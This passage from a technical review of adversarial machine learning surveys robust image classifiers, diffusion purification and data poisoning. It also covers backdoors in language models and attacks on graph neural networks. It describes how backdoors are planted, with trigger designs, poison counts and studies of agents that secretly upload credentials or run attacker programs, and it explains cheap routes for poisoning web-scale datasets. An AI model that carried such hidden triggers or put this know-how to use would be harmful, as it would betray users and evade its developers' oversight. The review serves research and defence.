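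The loss of clean accuracy looks small in the table because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network there is older and smaller. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with more suitable ordinary ones. The best ordinary models score 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the most robust models. Part of that gap comes from better network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is rougher because Bunzel often had to substitute a related design when the exact one had no published result.

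MixedNUTS recovers some of the accuracy that robust networks lose on clean images by combining a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. Its accuracy is 95.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack.

All these figures also depend on the chosen budget. In a small test by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three networks trained to resist small pixel changes got between 22% and 39% right. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tried nine types of attack on 16 defended models. When the attacker could choose the worst type for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

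### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. Defenders have used this process to clean up adversarial examples. They add some noise to the incoming image, which should mask the attacker's change, then use the diffusion model to remove both. An ordinary classifier labels the result. This defence is appealing because the classifier doesn't have to be retrained.

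This diffusion-based defence combines randomness with a long chain of computation, two of the features that had made earlier tests unreliable. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests of the defence had used incorrect gradients for the diffusion steps and too few random draws. The defence's robustness collapsed when both errors were corrected. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

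The number of draws matters because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the defence misclassifies an altered image 30% of the time, it will usually pass a single trial, but the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 97%. A defender can respond by purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote, but Kassis and colleagues broke that version too.

Diffusion models have been more useful to defenders as a source of training images than as protection for classifiers that are already trained. They generated the 50 million images used for the 2023 result on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training on those images produced robustness that has so far withstood adaptive attacks.

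### Can an AI agent do the attacker's work?

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be easy to study, and 51 implementations from real research code.

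| Model | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 or 9 of 51 (12% or 18%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The paper gives two counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code, rounded to 13% and 17%. The gap between exercises and real code is large by either count.

Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages, which shows where the agent got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. One-step attacks worked on 13, and multi-step attacks on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack, when the agent was trying to run unfamiliar code or find differentiable substitutes. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because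 the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

The agent never found the right correction when a defence had obfuscated gradients that the agent could calculate but not usefully follow. This supports Tramèr and colleagues for the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. However, ordinary software engineering problems caused many of those models' failures, and Carlini and colleagues noted that agents had gone from solving 4% of tasks on a software engineering benchmark to 55% in less than a year. The results are therefore probably a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

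### Problems that are harder to define

Adaptive attacks also overcame twelve defences for language models in 2025. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on such models faces worse problems than research on images did. An image attack has the clear goal of causing a wrong label, and anyone can check that it stays within a set limit on changes to the image. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and there is no obvious limit on what an attacker may write.

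Success is also harder to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be attacked. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

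Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security, which is inherently messier. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be generally true, but say it mostly reflects better protection against typical attacks, and that protection against worst-case attacks has barely improved. A third objection is that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough in practice. They agree that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems prevent the rigorous adaptive tests that exposed weaknesses in earlier defences.

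They recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real security risk or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers with the second aim study small, well-defined problems. Their example of such a problem is small changes to images, even though they consider it largely unsolved after a decade. The history of RobustBench gives the recommendation some support. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, but researchers could tell which improvements were real because they all used the same perturbation budget and the same attacks.

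## Poisoning and backdoors in deep networks, 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training protects a model against altered inputs, but it relies on sound training data. In 2017 researchers could calculate effective poisoning data for support vector machines but not for deep networks. They have since found ways to calculate it for deep networks too, and developers have begun to train on text and images from the public web, to which almost anyone can add.

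### Tracing the training backwards

The 2012 attack on support vector machines relied on the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero once training has finished. For a model with weights w, this condition gives the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned example x_c:

−(∇_xc ∇_w L) H⁻¹ ∇_w V

Here L is the training loss and V is the loss on clean validation data. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, with one row and one column for every weight.

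In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain why this method does not scale. With p weights, storing H takes memory proportional to p², and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. They wanted to attack a small image network with about 450,000 weights, for which H would have 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes. An iterative method can avoid building H, but it still requires training to reach the minimum almost exactly. Developers usually stop training deep networks before the gradient reaches zero, so the formula does not hold.

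Back-gradient poisoning replaces the condition with the training steps themselves. If training consists of T updates of the form

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇_w L(wₜ, x_c)

then the final weights depend on x_c through a known chain of calculations, and the attacker can differentiate the chain from the last step to the first. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running the updates in reverse. The time needed grows in proportion to T.

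In the earlier example with 100 numbers, a fully trained w moves by 0.01 for each unit that the attacker moves the poisoned number. A short training run gives nearly the same result. If each step closes 20% of the remaining gap between w and its final value, ten steps close 89% of the original gap, and w moves by 0.0089 per unit. The gradient that the attacker computes from the short run is therefore slightly too small but has the right sign.

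Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the image network on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poisoned images raised its error rate only slightly, while the same attack raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, but acknowledged that they had tested only a very small amount of poison. *MetaPoison* (2020) introduced a better approximation of the nested problem and poisoned deep networks trained from random starting weights. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence of resilience, much like the failure of the copying attack on PDF detectors.

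### Three aims

Some attackers want to reduce a model's overall accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked spam classifiers trained on 100 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network rose to 25%. A developer can easily notice damage on this scale by testing the model on ordinary email.

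An attacker can avoid this by aiming at one chosen input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did so with images that had correct labels. Such an attack is called clean-label poisoning, and it works even if the victim checks every label. To make the network mistake a target image t for another class, the attacker takes an ordinary image b from that class and solves:

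minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The function f gives the network's internal representation of an image, just before the final layer. The first term makes the representation of the poisoned image x similar to that of t. The second term keeps x looking like b, so a person gives it b's label. Training then adjusts the final layer to assign x's representation to b's class, so the network assigns t to that class too.

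A single poisoned image was enough when the victim kept an existing network and retrained only its final layer. When the victim trained every layer, the network could learn to tell the poisoned image and the target apart, so Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended into it. The focused attack on SpamBayes had already combined correct labels with a single chosen target in 2008, but its poisoned emails openly contained the target email's words. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) notes that the early clean-label attacks on networks required full knowledge of the model, and presents one that transfers to unknown networks.

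A network with a backdoor keeps its ordinary accuracy but gives the wrong output for any input that contains a trigger, so the attacker need not choose the input in advance. The trigger can be a sticker, a phrase or, in graph models, a small group of added nodes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who pay someone else to train a network or who download one. They built a classifier for US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a special sticker was present. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network for another task, where the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average. This attacker controls the whole training process and so has far more power than one who can only add a few examples to someone else's data.

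### Filters that remove outliers

Data sanitisation defences filter out unusual training examples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested several such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Some removed examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, some removed those with a high training loss, and some removed those that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data.

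Filters that remove suspicious training data stopped many existing attacks, which had not been designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks with the filters in mind, and all three got past a broad range of them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

The new attacks constrain their search to poisoned examples that escape the filter, and place those examples close together. A single strange email stands out because it has no close neighbours, but in a group of 20 similar strange emails, each has 19 close neighbours and looks normal to the filter.

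Newer filters still struggle when the amount of poisoned data isn't known in advance. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine types of data such as images and text, estimates the amount itself. When one attack poisoned 20% of the data, the filter removed 20.07% and caught every poisoned example, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4%. When another attack poisoned 25%, the filter had to discard half the data to catch every poisoned example, and so lost a third of the clean ones. It can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, which is a serious weakness if an attacker needs only a few hundred.

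### Getting poison into web-scale data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large datasets and described two ways to get malicious examples into them. One exploits datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new images at the old addresses, and developers who later download the dataset will receive them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, this would let an attacker poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

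The second attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at predictable times. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied, leaving moderators too little time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. A dataset can include a digital fingerprint of every file, so that the download program rejects files that have changed. Dataset builders can copy pages in a random order, or wait for moderators' corrections and apply them before finishing the dataset. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset at the time.

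Neither defence helps when the poison is already on a page and nobody objects to it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can place text on many websites through public discussion features. It also gives a way to estimate how much of this text survives web crawling and dataset builders' filters to reach the training data, where it can do harm.

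### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are normally trained on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data.

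Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

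The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for other behaviours and for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more. With the 1,000-example dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

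The study does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, the largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they trained a model with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. That test favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a real developer would not know what that behaviour was.

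Other evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data. Three of its four attacks had measurable effects after later training, but an attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not persist as strongly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

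### A share or a number?

Souly and colleagues argue that researchers should measure an attacker's budget by the number of poisoned items. A plausible reason is that clean data rarely contain the trigger, so adding more does little to weaken the backdoor. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked mainly on rare words for a similar reason.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested this by varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Their backdoor made an AI agent secretly upload a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it reliably, even when almost half the data was poisoned. The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among successful backdoors, 31 of 36 almost never activated without the trigger when poisoned examples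 did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weak evidence about web-scale datasets.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. With only the poisoned data, the model could link the hidden German influence to either the task of writing lists or the name. The clean lists involved the same task without that influence, so the model linked German to the name.

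When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and vanished when none or all were. A test that trains only on suspicious data could therefore miss a working backdoor. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The number needed also depends on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a trigger called for a command to download and run the attacker's program. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the command when poison made up 0.1% of the initial data.

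| Model parameters | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These backdoors survived the later training, including training on pairs of better and worse answers. Poison that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations was less effective than poison that stated the rule, achieving only 3.2% on the largest model with the file-path trigger.

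Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with far fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full 0.1% poisoning rate, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters, because all the models trained on the same amount of text and reducing one also reduced the other.

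A backdoor's success also does not vary with model size in a simple way. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a misclassification backdoor almost always worked in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet Llama 3.1 8B was more susceptible than the other models to a different backdoor, which stopped it from refusing requests.

Theory only partly supports the claim that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed how strong a trigger must be when poison makes up a share π of one class. In a linear model, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. In a simple model that learns its own features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only about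 three times as strong. This helps explain why tiny shares can work. But the trigger must still get stronger as the share falls, and the analysis assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples is not a variable in it.

The poisoned share of the training data remains a useful measure of an attacker's budget when the goal is to lower a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They poisoned larger shares of the data than backdoor studies do. In this kind of attack, poisoned and clean text affect the same predictions, so clean text directly counteracts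 the poison. A developer who doubles the clean data can therefore expect less general damage from a fixed amount of poison, but can't count on the same protection against a backdoor.

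## The first attacks on graph neural networks, 2018

A graph neural network mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change how it classifies a node by changing the node's links. Suppose a bank's model scores each customer from the customer's own features, averages that score with the neighbours' scores, and treats a positive average as fraud. A fraudster is linked to two accomplices, and all three score +1, so the fraudster's average is 1. If the fraudster adds links to two customers who each score −3, the average falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/5 = −0.6. The model then classifies the fraudster as honest, although the fraudster's own features have not changed. With ten accomplices instead of two, the fraudster would need four such links.

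A two-layer GCN combines information from neighbours twice, so a node's score also depends on its neighbours' links. Suppose the toy model also averages twice and nobody has any other links. Adding two links to the fraudster is still enough, and brings the final score to −0.12. An attacker who can add links only to the accomplices needs three if both accomplices receive some, or seven if they all go to one.

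Two groups published attacks on graph neural networks in 2018. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack, which changes links and features to make the network misclassify one chosen node. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues trained a program to choose which links to change.

### The attacker in Nettack

Nettack involves a target, which is the node the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker can manipulate other nodes but not the target. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a system classifies another account.

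The attacker may change the features of the attacker nodes, and may add or remove any edge with at least one end at an attacker node. A budget Δ limits the total number of flipped edges and features. The attacker then faces two nested problems:

- attacker (outer): choose a graph A′ and features X′ within these limits to maximise the target's highest log-probability for a wrong class minus its log-probability for the original class
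- learner (inner): choose θ to minimise the training loss on A′ and X′

The 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines used a gradient to solve the same kind of nested problem. Zügner and colleagues could not do this, because edges are either present or absent and a GCN has too many parameters, so they attacked a surrogate model instead.

### A linear surrogate and a greedy search

The surrogate is a GCN without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The two sets of weights then merge into one, W, and the model becomes

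Z = softmax(Â²XW)

The attacker can ignore softmax because the raw scores Â²XW give the same margin as the log-probabilities. The attacker trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps W fixed. Each of the target's scores is a weighted sum over the features of all nodes within two steps, and the attacker can calculate exactly how any single flip would change it.

Nettack repeats the following steps until it has used up the budget:

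1. List every edge flip and feature flip that the rules permit.
2. Calculate the target's margin on the surrogate after each one.
3. Make the flip that lowers the margin most.

In the fraud example, with one round of averaging, dropping a link to an accomplice leaves the average at 1. Adding a link to a customer who scores −1 lowers it to 0.5, and adding a link to one who scores −3 lowers it to 0, so Nettack would add the link to the customer who scores −3.

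A target in Cora has 2,707 possible edges, so there are about 3.3 billion ways to flip three of them. This greedy search scores only about 8,100 flips to choose three, but it can miss edges that do little harm alone but a lot together. Each flip is also quick to score, because it changes few of the entries of Â² that affect the target, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of those entries without recalculating the rest.

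Zügner and colleagues trained the real model on the altered graph only after this search, then checked whether it misclassified the target. Every reported success is therefore also a case of transfer from the surrogate.

### Two tests in place of "imperceptible"

People can't judge by eye whether two graphs with thousands of nodes differ, as they can with two photographs, so Zügner and colleagues allowed only changes that preserve two statistical properties of the original data.

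One test concerns degrees, the numbers of links that nodes have. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. The test estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for both sets of degrees combined. It then calculates

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with two separate exponents − log-likelihood with one shared exponent)

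A large Λ means the two graphs probably follow different power laws. Statisticians usually reject a shared law when Λ exceeds 3.84. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004, a limit so strict that two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time.

The other test lets an attacker delete any word from a paper but add only words that fit the ones already there. It measures a new word's fit as the probability of reaching it by picking one of the paper's original words at random, then picking at random one of the words that have appeared alongside that word in some paper. The attacker may add the new word if this probability is more than half the highest that any word could have.

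Suppose a paper contains "posterior", "inference" and "method", which have appeared alongside 100, 200 and 1,000 other words. A word that has appeared with all three would have a probability of (1/100 + 1/200 + 1/1,000)/3, or 0.0053, so the threshold is half that, 0.0027. A word seen only with "posterior" scores 0.0033 and passes. A word seen with both "inference" and "method" scores 0.0020 and fails, because those two words are weaker evidence of the paper's topic.

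With the restriction, the words the attack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which occur 25 and 28 times in that class. Without it, they included "david", which never occurs there. Together, the two tests weakened the attack only slightly. Neither checks whether the altered paper still belongs in its original class.

### What Nettack achieved

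Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML (a version of Cora with 2,810 papers), the citation network Citeseer, and PolBlogs (a network of political blogs). For each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. The number of changes the attacker could make was the target's degree plus two. In influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

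They tested the altered graphs on a GCN and two other models: Column Network (CLN), which also combines information from neighbouring nodes, and DeepWalk, which uses only the links. The table shows the share of targets that each model still classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph.

| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | CLN, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
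| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient sign, direct | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links, direct | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack almost always succeeded against the GCN. The influencer attack reduced the share of correct predictions on Cora-ML from 0.90 to 0.67, a smaller drop than the random attack caused by using class labels to pick random nodes of other classes and linking the target to them. Being able to modify the target directly therefore mattered more than choosing the changes well.

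The budget was generous enough for the attacker to remove every link the target had and still make two more changes. Papers in Cora-ML have 5.68 links on average, so the attacker could typically make seven or eight changes. On the surrogate, about three were usually enough to cause an error.

The attack was allowed more changes when its target had more links, so well-connected targets had little protection. After the attack, the classifier correctly classified only 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100.

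By default, the attacker knows the whole graph, its features and the training labels, but not the model. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only part of the graph, which it used both to train its surrogate and to choose its changes. A direct attack needed to see only 10% of the graph to do significant damage, although it needed more changes than with the full graph. An influencer attack needed to see 75%. The visible part always consisted of the nodes closest to the target, which matter most to a two-layer model, so the result is weak evidence of how well an attacker would do with a random 10% of the nodes.

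Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, retested Nettack with fixed budgets of one to five links and on models they had tuned. They objected that the original paper targeted too few well-connected nodes and gave no standard deviations or public data splits. Their 50 targets included the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. They also added a simple attack that randomly adds or removes links at the target, favouring new neighbours that already have many links. The table shows how many targets a GCN misclassified after retraining.

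| Graph | Nettack, 1 edge | Nettack, 5 edges | Simple attack, 1 edge | Simple attack, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33% | 63% | 15% | 35% |
| Citeseer | 36% | 63% | 16% | 43% |
| PubMed | 34% | 58% | 10% | 23% |
| Squirrel | 3% | 2% | 35% | 71% |

Nettack still had the best average rank of seven attacks on the three citation networks. It almost completely failed on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, while the simple attack did very well. Nettack's success in 2018 therefore depended partly on using graphs in which neighbours tend to share a class.

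When attackers could make only a fixed number of changes, well-connected nodes were also much harder to attack. On the Cora citation network, three of the strongest attacks caused errors on an average of 88% of targets with one link but only 18% of those with 15 links. Nettack did not finish within a 120-hour limit on a citation network of 169,343 papers.

### Attacks from two steps away

Nettack's influencer attacks had modest results partly because of how it searches and partly because GCNs are fairly robust to them. In *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Takahashi (2020) changed the features of a single node and no links. The attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

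The altered node's influence shrinks as the model averages it with others, so the choice of node matters. Takahashi scores a node two steps from the target by adding up 1/n for each neighbour that connects them, where n is that neighbour's number of links. A node connected through one neighbour with two links scores 0.5, which makes it a better choice than a node connected through two neighbours with ten links each, which scores 0.2.

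With this rule, the attack succeeded for 99% of targets from two steps away on Cora-ML and Citeseer. With a randomly chosen node, it still succeeded at least 92% of the time. However, the attacker had no fixed budget and could give features any value between 0 and 1, whereas the real features only record whether a word is in a paper. The result shows that a two-layer GCN carries harmful information over two steps, but a realistic edit to one paper might do less damage.

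### Learning which edge to delete

Dai and colleagues gave the attacker less knowledge and allowed far fewer changes to the graph. Their main method, RL-S2V, gets only predicted labels from the target model. It uses reinforcement learning to learn the attack by trial and error. At each step, it takes the current graph and the target node as input and chooses an edge to add or delete. After the last permitted change, it receives a reward of +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if not.

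RL-S2V learns a function Q that estimates the final reward for each possible move. Cora has too many possible edges to score them all at every turn, so RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge and then the other, which requires computing about 5,400 scores. Q is a graph neural network, and RL-S2V uses the same Q for every target, so once trained it can also attack nodes on which it has never queried the model.

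For node classification, the GCN was already trained, and the attacker could only delete one edge within two steps of the target node. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on the test nodes of each network. One of these networks, Finance, contains 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the model had to identify abnormal transactions in it.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Finance |
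|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0% | 71.6% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Gradient (white-box) | 71.3% | 63.0% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| RL-S2V (black-box) | 71.2% | 62.7% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Best possible deletion | 70.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

Dai and colleagues found the last row by trying every permitted deletion. RL-S2V came within about one percentage point of the best possible attack on all four graphs. It was weaker when it had to attack new targets without querying the model. In that setting, it reduced accuracy on Cora from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best possible deletion would have reduced it to 70.8%. Randomly dropping edges during training reduced the attacks' effect by only about one point.

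These figures look far less alarming than Nettack's, mainly because the attacks were allowed fewer changes. One deletion caused errors on about 12% of the Cora papers that the model had classified correctly. Two edge changes would reduce accuracy to 60% or lower, but Dai and colleagues considered two deletions too large a change in graphs where nodes have so few links. By that standard, most of Nettack's attacks would also change too much.

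They also asked whether an attack might change the correct answer. In one of their examples, the deleted edge had connected a paper to a large group of papers from its own class, and they judged the model's new answer reasonable. To rule this out, they ran a separate experiment on artificial graphs, where the task was to count the disconnected pieces of each graph. The correct count can be checked after a change, so any errors were certainly the model's. On graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V reduced the accuracy of the most accurate model from 97.9% to 49.5%.

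### What carried over

Nettack and RL-S2V both built on the threat models developed for spam filters and image classifiers. Jin and colleagues later classified Nettack as a grey-box attack that can work as evasion or poisoning, and RL-S2V as a black-box evasion attack.

| Part of the threat model | Spam filters and images | Nettack | RL-S2V on nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An error on a chosen input | An error on a chosen node | An error on a chosen node |
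| What the attacker changes | The input itself | Links and features of the target or of other nodes | A link within two steps of the target |
| Knowledge | White-, grey- or black-box | Graph, features and training labels | Predicted labels |
| Budget | Number of words or pixels, or a distance | The target's degree plus two | One deletion |
| Hiding the change | Changes too small to see | Tests on degrees and word combinations | A single change close to the target |
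| Search | Mostly gradients | Greedy search on a surrogate | Reinforcement learning |
| Timing | Evasion or poisoning | Both | Evasion |

The attacker's goal and the distinction between white-box and black-box attackers needed little change for graphs. Other assumptions caused difficulties because, unlike in collections of separate emails or photographs, nodes in a graph depend on each other, links are discrete, and test nodes are present during training.

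### Nodes depend on one another

Zügner and colleagues thought it unclear beforehand how the dependence between nodes would affect robustness. Neighbours might make a prediction more robust by supplying extra evidence, or they might spread the effects of an attack. In Torkamani and Lowd's 2013 tests, links had done both, depending on the strength of the attack.

Influencer attacks also make manipulation harder to trace, because the misclassified node may be genuine and the model may still classify the manipulated node correctly.

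An attack on one node can cause errors on other nodes the attacker did not target. Takahashi calls these errors infections and proposes a version of the attack that adds a penalty for each one. Infections matter to an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but Nettack's success rate does not include them.

Dependence between nodes also affects how to interpret an accuracy figure. The 71.2% that Dai and colleagues report on Cora combines results from many altered graphs, because each test paper has its own copy, with one deletion chosen to make the model misclassify that paper. An attacker who had to cause all those errors in a single graph would need many deletions, and a deletion that causes an error on one paper might help the model classify another correctly.

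### Links are discrete

An attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image by a tiny amount each, but has to add or remove whole links between papers in a citation graph.

There is also less agreement on how to measure distance between graphs than between images. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, list several possible measures, such as the number of neighbours two nodes share, but note that few researchers had studied them in depth as limits on an attacker.

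Gradients also become less reliable. In the fraud example with one round of averaging, if the strength of the new link can vary between 0 and 1, the gradient at zero gives an estimated drop in the average of 1.33 for a full link, but the real drop is 1. For two links the estimate is 2.67 and the real drop is 1.6, because each new neighbour reduces the weight of the others. On real graphs, Zügner and colleagues found edges for which the gradient had the wrong sign. *EvA* reports similar errors, and also finds that flipping edges together can have a different effect from flipping them one at a time.

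The 2018 results on gradient attacks against graphs are mixed, although Zügner and colleagues concluded that gradient methods are poorly suited to graphs. On PolBlogs, the gradient sign attack left 41% of predictions correct, compared with only 6% for Nettack. On Cora-ML, the two attacks performed about equally well. In Dai and colleagues' node experiments, the gradient attack almost matched the best possible edge deletion. It did much worse on some of their artificial graphs, where the model combines all nodes into one answer and the gradient looks similar for most edges. Gradients can therefore work well for choosing a single deletion near one node but poorly in other settings.

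Because changes to a graph are discrete, researchers can check every possible attack when the budget is one deletion, and so measure the exact accuracy under the worst attack. They can't do this for an image with thousands of pixels.

### Test nodes are present in training

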